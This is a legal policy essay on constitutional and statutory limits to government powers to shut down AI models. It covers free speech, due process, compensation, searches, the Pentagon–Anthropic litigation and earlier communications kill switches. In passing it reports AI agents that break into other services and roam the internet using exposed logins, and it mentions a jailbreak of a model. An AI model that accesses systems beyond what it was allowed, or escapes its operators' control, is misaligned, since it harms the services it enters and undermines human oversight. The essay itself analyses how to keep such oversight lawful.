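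The *Bernstein* ruling is well known, but it carries limited weight as precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. Two other appeals courts have since agreed that code is speech. In 2001, one of them still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

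It is fairly settled that publishing source code is speech, but whether running a model is speech remains untested. Programmers can read source code to learn how something works, but nobody reads billions of model weights that way, and customers never see the weights. A developer might do better to argue that the model's answers are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death. Higher courts appear not to have settled the question.

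Users have a separate claim, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it. Someone who relies on a model for research could argue that a shutdown similarly restricts their right to receive information.

The government's best answer to a First Amendment challenge is the TikTok case. Congress had told the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, even though about 170 million Americans used the app. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied but accepted that Congress was worried about China collecting users' data, a concern unrelated to the content of the videos. However, Congress had debated that law and given the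 company 270 days to comply, whereas in June 2026 a few officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

A shutdown order also blocks the model's future answers, most of which would be harmless. Lawyers call a ban on future speech a prior restraint, and courts are very reluctant to allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would damage national security.

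Supporters of a shutdown power can reply by citing a 1986 case about an adult bookshop in New York State. Officials wanted to close the shop because people were using it for prostitution, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't protect it from closure, since the officials were not objecting to the books. By the same reasoning, a government that stops an AI agent for breaking into Hugging Face is objecting to the break-in rather than to any speech.

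That reply is convincing for a rogue agent but much less so for a jailbreak, where officials fear what the model will write for a user. It is weakest when the government orders a company to disable one of a model's abilities because officials disapprove of the information it provides. In a 1965 case about film censorship in Maryland, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a ban in force and prove the case there. Lieu and Moran's bill instead makes the company go to court. If judges decide that a model's answers are speech, orders to disable an ability because of the information it provides could fail for putting that burden on the company.

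Congress has also protected information by statute. The Berman Amendment bars presidents from using their emergency economic powers, the basis for most sanctions, to block "informational materials". Legion LegalTech invoked the amendment in its lawsuit, according to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order. The amendment doesn't restrict the 2018 export act that Lutnick used, so it would matter more if a future administration tried to stop a model through sanctions. The export regulations have a similar exception for software that is already widely available. According to the essay, Anthropic could plausibly have used that exception, though Fable 5's weights were never public.

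### Shutting down first and hearing the company later

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not take away property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a hearing beforehand. Courts have long made an exception for emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize food they believed was rotten without hearing from its owner first, because the owner could sue afterwards.

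A closer comparison is a 1981 case in which the Supreme Court upheld federal inspectors' power to immediately close a coal mine that endangers the public. The Court allowed this because the mining law provided a prompt review afterwards. The Interior Department must answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and a closure lapses after 30 days unless there has been a public hearing.

Settled law therefore lets the government act first in some cases, but nobody knows how much review a court would require for an AI model. Lieu and Moran's draft has a similar five-day deadline, but an unanswered appeal fails and the order never expires.

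Supporters argue that waiting for a hearing would be dangerous. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) describes OpenAI's models roaming the internet for four days and using exposed logins to enter at least four public services. This is a good argument against a hearing that takes weeks, but not against asking a judge at all, since a judge can rule on an urgent request in a few hours.

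A company also needs to know the case against it. President Obama cited national security when he ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government should have shown Ralls its unclassified evidence and let it respond. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence before the June order, so it might have had a good claim under this ruling. But the wind farm review took months, and in an emergency judges would probably let the government hand over its evidence after the shutdown.

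Export law gives companies even less protection than Lieu and Moran's bill, which would at least allow an appeal to the D.C. Circuit, though that might be slow. The 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge a federal agency in court. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or beyond the department's powers, but it can't simply argue that the decision was unreasonable.

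A shutdown is also easier to justify if officials can undo it. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) apply American due process rules to hypothetical future AI systems with legal personhood. They conclude that permanent deletion could be hard to justify, but that the law would allow a reversible suspension in almost every case relevant to safety. No AI system is a legal person today, but reversibility also matters to the owners of current models, because a developer whose weights are preserved can resume work after a mistaken order, having lost only time.

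### Who pays when a shutdown is lawful?

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but this probably wouldn't help a developer much. In 1942 the government ordered most American gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more useful wartime work. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing, because it had stopped the mining without taking over the mines. An order to stop running a model is very similar.

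Customers have an even weaker claim. In 1923 the Supreme Court rejected a claim from a company that lost a valuable steel contract when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. A firm like Legion LegalTech, which lost access to somebody else's model, would probably fail for the same reason.

Otherwise, courts usually consider how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the kind of action the government took. The length of a restriction also matters, though even a long one may not require payment. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically require payment, and Fable 5 was offline for only 18 days.

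Chip licences could give owners a stronger claim, especially if the government imposed them on chips already sold, because an ordinary processor would then need official permission to work. Someone who bought the chip knowing about the licence would have a weaker claim. Courts have not ruled on either situation.

Congress could compensate developers even if the Constitution doesn't require it, much as Britain's NC12 would let a court compensate some data centre operators. It shouldn't pay every developer, because some of the money would go to companies whose carelessness had caused the emergency. It could avoid this by paying only when an order turns out to have been unjustified, and it could compensate customers too. Officials might hesitate in a real emergency if their agency had to cover these payments, so the money should come from a general fund.

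### What could inspectors read?

Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, CISA could inspect a company's premises or its telemetry, the data a system records about its own operation, to check that the company has obeyed an order. CISA could also subpoena documents and testimony. The draft doesn't define telemetry, so the term might cover only a record of which machines are running, or it might include everything users typed.

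The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a workplace without the owner's consent. In 2015 it struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police read hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. So an AI company could normally challenge a subpoena before obeying it.

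The warrant requirement has an exception for closely regulated industries. The Supreme Court has recognised only a few, among them gun dealing and mining, and in 2015 it declined to add hotels. The government would presumably argue that advanced AI is dangerous enough to qualify. But few federal rules apply specifically to AI developers, so that argument is difficult unless Congress passes many more.

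The law is less clear about users. Under an older rule, people who give information to a company lose much of their constitutional protection for it. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply that rule to long-term mobile phone location records because they revealed so much about the phone's owner. Conversations with an AI model can reveal more, but courts have still decided few cases about them.

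Congress could avoid most of this problem by defining telemetry narrowly. To confirm that a model has stopped, inspectors need to know whether any machine has its weights loaded and is answering requests, but they don't need to read the requests. They might need to read some conversations to find out why an agent attacked another company, and the bill could require a warrant for that.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

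Officials could also use a shutdown power to punish a company they dislike. The best-documented case relevant to this danger involves government contracts. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, restricting Claude's use by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work, but not by other customers.

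The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech. The judge barred it from enforcing a set of measures against Anthropic (CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, the judge found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism during the contract talks and was not based on a credible threat.

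Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached a different result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the department had enough reason to see Claude as a security risk covered by that law, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

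The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. They show that judges can disagree sharply about officials' motives in the same dispute, and that an official with two legal powers may keep one after losing the other. They don't prove that the government invented a security problem to punish a critic, since one court found that the government had sufficient reason to act.

The D.C. Circuit also took more than four months to decide the case, from arguments on 19 May to a ruling on 25 September. Appeals under the AI Kill Switch Act would go to the same court, with no deadline. Judges can suspend an order while they consider it, but might be reluctant to if the government says the model is dangerous.

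The majority's reasoning creates a problem for kill switch laws. Lieu and Moran want every large developer to keep the ability to stop its models after customers start using them, but the Pentagon treated a developer's control over its models as a reason to exclude that developer. Congress could deal with this by exempting copies that the government runs on its own systems, but then the developer couldn't stop those copies if they went wrong. CCIA, a technology industry group, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves other contractors less certain of where they stand.

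Some critics see the June order as part of the same dispute. Rozenshtein points out that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. A different department issued the order, the jailbreak was real, and Commerce lifted the restrictions within three weeks, which a government trying to ruin Anthropic would have been very unlikely to do.

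States have a limited ability to resist federal action against an AI company. California's Executive Order N-5-26 directs the state's chief information security officer to review federal supply-chain designations independently and ignore improper ones when the state buys technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*. This could protect a company's sales to the state, but California couldn't turn a model back on after a federal shutdown order.

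### Pressure without an order

Officials may not need to issue an order if companies expect one. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that AI developers already give in to informal requests because they fear what the government might do otherwise. Leicht's examples include Anthropic's stalled plan to give more organisations access to Mythos and OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-5.6. A recent executive order, EO 14409, gives the National Security Agency a central role in deciding which models raise security concerns. Once the agency sees models before release, it could delay them just by taking longer over its tests.

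The Supreme Court set one limit in a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, when it unanimously held that officials may not threaten companies to suppress someone else's speech. But to enforce that limit, a developer would have to sue the officials who might soon be testing its next model, and most developers would probably rather negotiate.

Leicht expects the government to take more control of AI whatever its critics say, and wants to divide that control among more people. Civilian agencies would keep a share of the work, because Congress finds intelligence agencies harder to supervise. Outside evaluators would test models, so that officials couldn't claim to be the only experts. Leicht also wants protection for whistleblowers and a modest law soon, because laws passed after a disaster, such as the Patriot Act of 2001, tend to give the executive more power. A hurried law could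 also do this, though Leicht accepts that a law written quickly would be somewhat worse.

### Who decides, what stops, and when

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed such a power in an essay published two days before Lutnick's letter. As Rozenshtein quotes him, Amodei wanted the government to have "the power to block or deter deployment" of a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

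The outside assessment is the important part of Amodei's proposal. In June an independent assessor could have checked Amazon's finding and compared Fable 5 with its rivals before anyone switched it off. But the assessment would be a weak protection if officials could replace an assessor whose results they disliked, or if developers could choose a lenient one. Amodei has a commercial interest in the proposal, since Anthropic can afford assessments that a smaller competitor might not, although the power he described would apply to his own models first.

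Klaassen and Frazier ask who would decide to use a shutdown power, what it would stop and when. Amodei only partly answers these questions in his proposal. The government would stop a model's deployment in response to an unacceptable risk, but it is unclear whether this would include copies already in use. The questions are urgent because the public may accept a broad power. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

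Lieu and Moran's bill answers the questions more fully, but CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that it would give CISA far too much discretion over what counts as a serious AI risk. The four incidents listed in the bill do restrict the Secretary, but one of them covers disobedience in any "high-stakes context", which the draft does not define. The sponsors could reply that a rigid definition would soon be out of date, and that the D.C. Circuit could reject an unreasonable reading.

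The article recommends compulsory testing, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules instead of a shutdown power. These measures might well prevent some emergencies, but they wouldn't stop a model once an emergency had begun, so they would work better alongside a shutdown power than in place of one.

### Earlier powers to cut communications

Section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who has proclaimed a national emergency close radio stations or have the government take them over. In 1942 Congress extended the power to wired networks, but only during a war or threat of war and for up to six months afterward. The government must pay owners if it uses or controls their stations, but the section does not require payment if it only closes them. Lawyers disagree about how far the section covers the internet.

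In 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed a newer power, which would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and require operators of critical infrastructure to take protective measures, for 30 days at a time. Opponents called this an "internet kill switch". The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave presidents a broader power and that their bill would be more precise, much as Lieu now contrasts his bill with export law. The bill never passed. After Egypt's government cut off the country's internet in January 2011, the senators introduced a version stating that no official could shut down the internet, but it also failed.

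The Department of Homeland Security's Standard Operating Procedure 303, adopted in 2006, describes how to shut down mobile service in an emergency, for instance to stop somebody from detonating a bomb by phone. The campaign group EPIC asked for a copy in 2012, a year after BART, the San Francisco area's train operator, cut mobile service in some stations to disrupt a protest. In *EPIC v. DHS* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the department could withhold the procedure because publishing it might endanger lives.

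The Department of Homeland Security had a reasonable security argument for secrecy, since a bomber who knew the procedure might find a way around it. But secrecy also meant that the public couldn't judge when officials would use the procedure. The department would also run the AI kill switch, and Congress could require it to publish the criteria for a shutdown while keeping contact details and technical codes secret.

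In response to the BART shutdown, California passed a law in 2013 that offers a more useful model. Officials generally need a judge's order before they interrupt communications to protect public safety. If lives are in immediate danger and there is no time to get an order, they can act first, but they normally have to apply to a judge within six hours. California lawmakers who are now drafting an AI shutdown power could copy much of this law.

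### Montana's right to compute

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, limits how state and local government can restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources. Any restriction must be clearly necessary and narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest. This test is close to the strictest one that American courts use for constitutional rights.

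The law is compatible with some kinds of off switch. Its supporters said it would also require companies that use AI to run critical infrastructure to plan for shutting the system down and returning control to people. The system's operator controls that kind of switch, and the law gives Montana's governor no general power to use it.

A Montana data centre couldn't use the act against a federal shutdown order, because valid federal law overrides state law. It could use the act against a state order, but the state would almost certainly have a compelling interest in stopping an AI agent that was attacking a power grid. The act would offer more protection against a vague precaution, such as a state rule that required a licence for every large computer.

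### The civil liberties groups

By early December 2026, none of the groups that might have been expected to lead opposition to the AI Kill Switch Act appears to have taken a public position on it. They include the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the free speech group FIRE and the libertarian Cato Institute. The EFF organised much of the opposition to the Clipper Chip, and in 2010 it joined the ACLU and CDT in asking senators for clearer limits on the internet bill.

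Some of them have commented on related matters. In *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*, Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026) welcomed the order as the start of a needed discussion. They considered present harms, such as biased automated employment decisions, more pressing than rogue superintelligence. The ACLU (2026) was campaigning that month against a provision that would let companies seek waivers from financial regulations for AI experiments. In the Pentagon case, the ACLU and CDT filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic, and FIRE joined another.

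Their silence on the bill isn't approval. They may be waiting to see whether it advances, or they may have more urgent work.

### Comparing the legal limits

Legislators could combine several limits on a shutdown power. American law already has an example of each.

| Limit | What it helps to prevent | Main drawback | American example | In Lieu and Moran's draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow triggers | Orders made for unrelated reasons | May miss a new kind of danger | Coal mines that endanger the public | Partly |
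| A judge's prior approval | Orders based on weak evidence | Delay | California's communications law | No |
| An expiry date | Temporary orders that never end | Officials may have to renew during a crisis | Mine closures, 30 days without a hearing | No |
| A fast appeal | Long shutdowns made in error | Judges may have incomplete evidence | Mine closures, five days for temporary relief | Partly |
| Compensation | Losses for innocent companies | Cost to taxpayers | Government use of radio stations under section 706 | No |

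The details of each limit matter more than whether a law includes it. A 30-day expiry would have made no difference to Fable 5, which returned after 18 days. A three-day limit would have forced Lutnick to justify the order by the following Monday.

A short expiry date could also provide much of the protection of prior approval without the delay. Officials could stop a model immediately, but the order would lapse after three days unless a judge extended it. The government would then have to present its evidence in court, and a company could no longer lose simply because nobody answered its appeal. Judges may still defer to officials on national security, as the D.C. Circuit majority did, so the judge should have access to an independent technical adviser.

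When a shutdown order to a company expires, the company can switch its model back on, but when a refusal to renew a chip licence expires, the chip stays off until somebody issues a new licence. A law on chip licences would therefore have to require the issuer to renew them unless a judge had approved the refusal.

These limits would do little if officials could avoid them by using another law. In 1978 Congress made its new surveillance statute and the criminal wiretap law the only lawful ways to conduct certain kinds of wiretapping, so that a president couldn't bypass the new court procedure. Lieu and Moran's draft has no such clause, so the Commerce Department could still send a company a letter like the one it sent in June.
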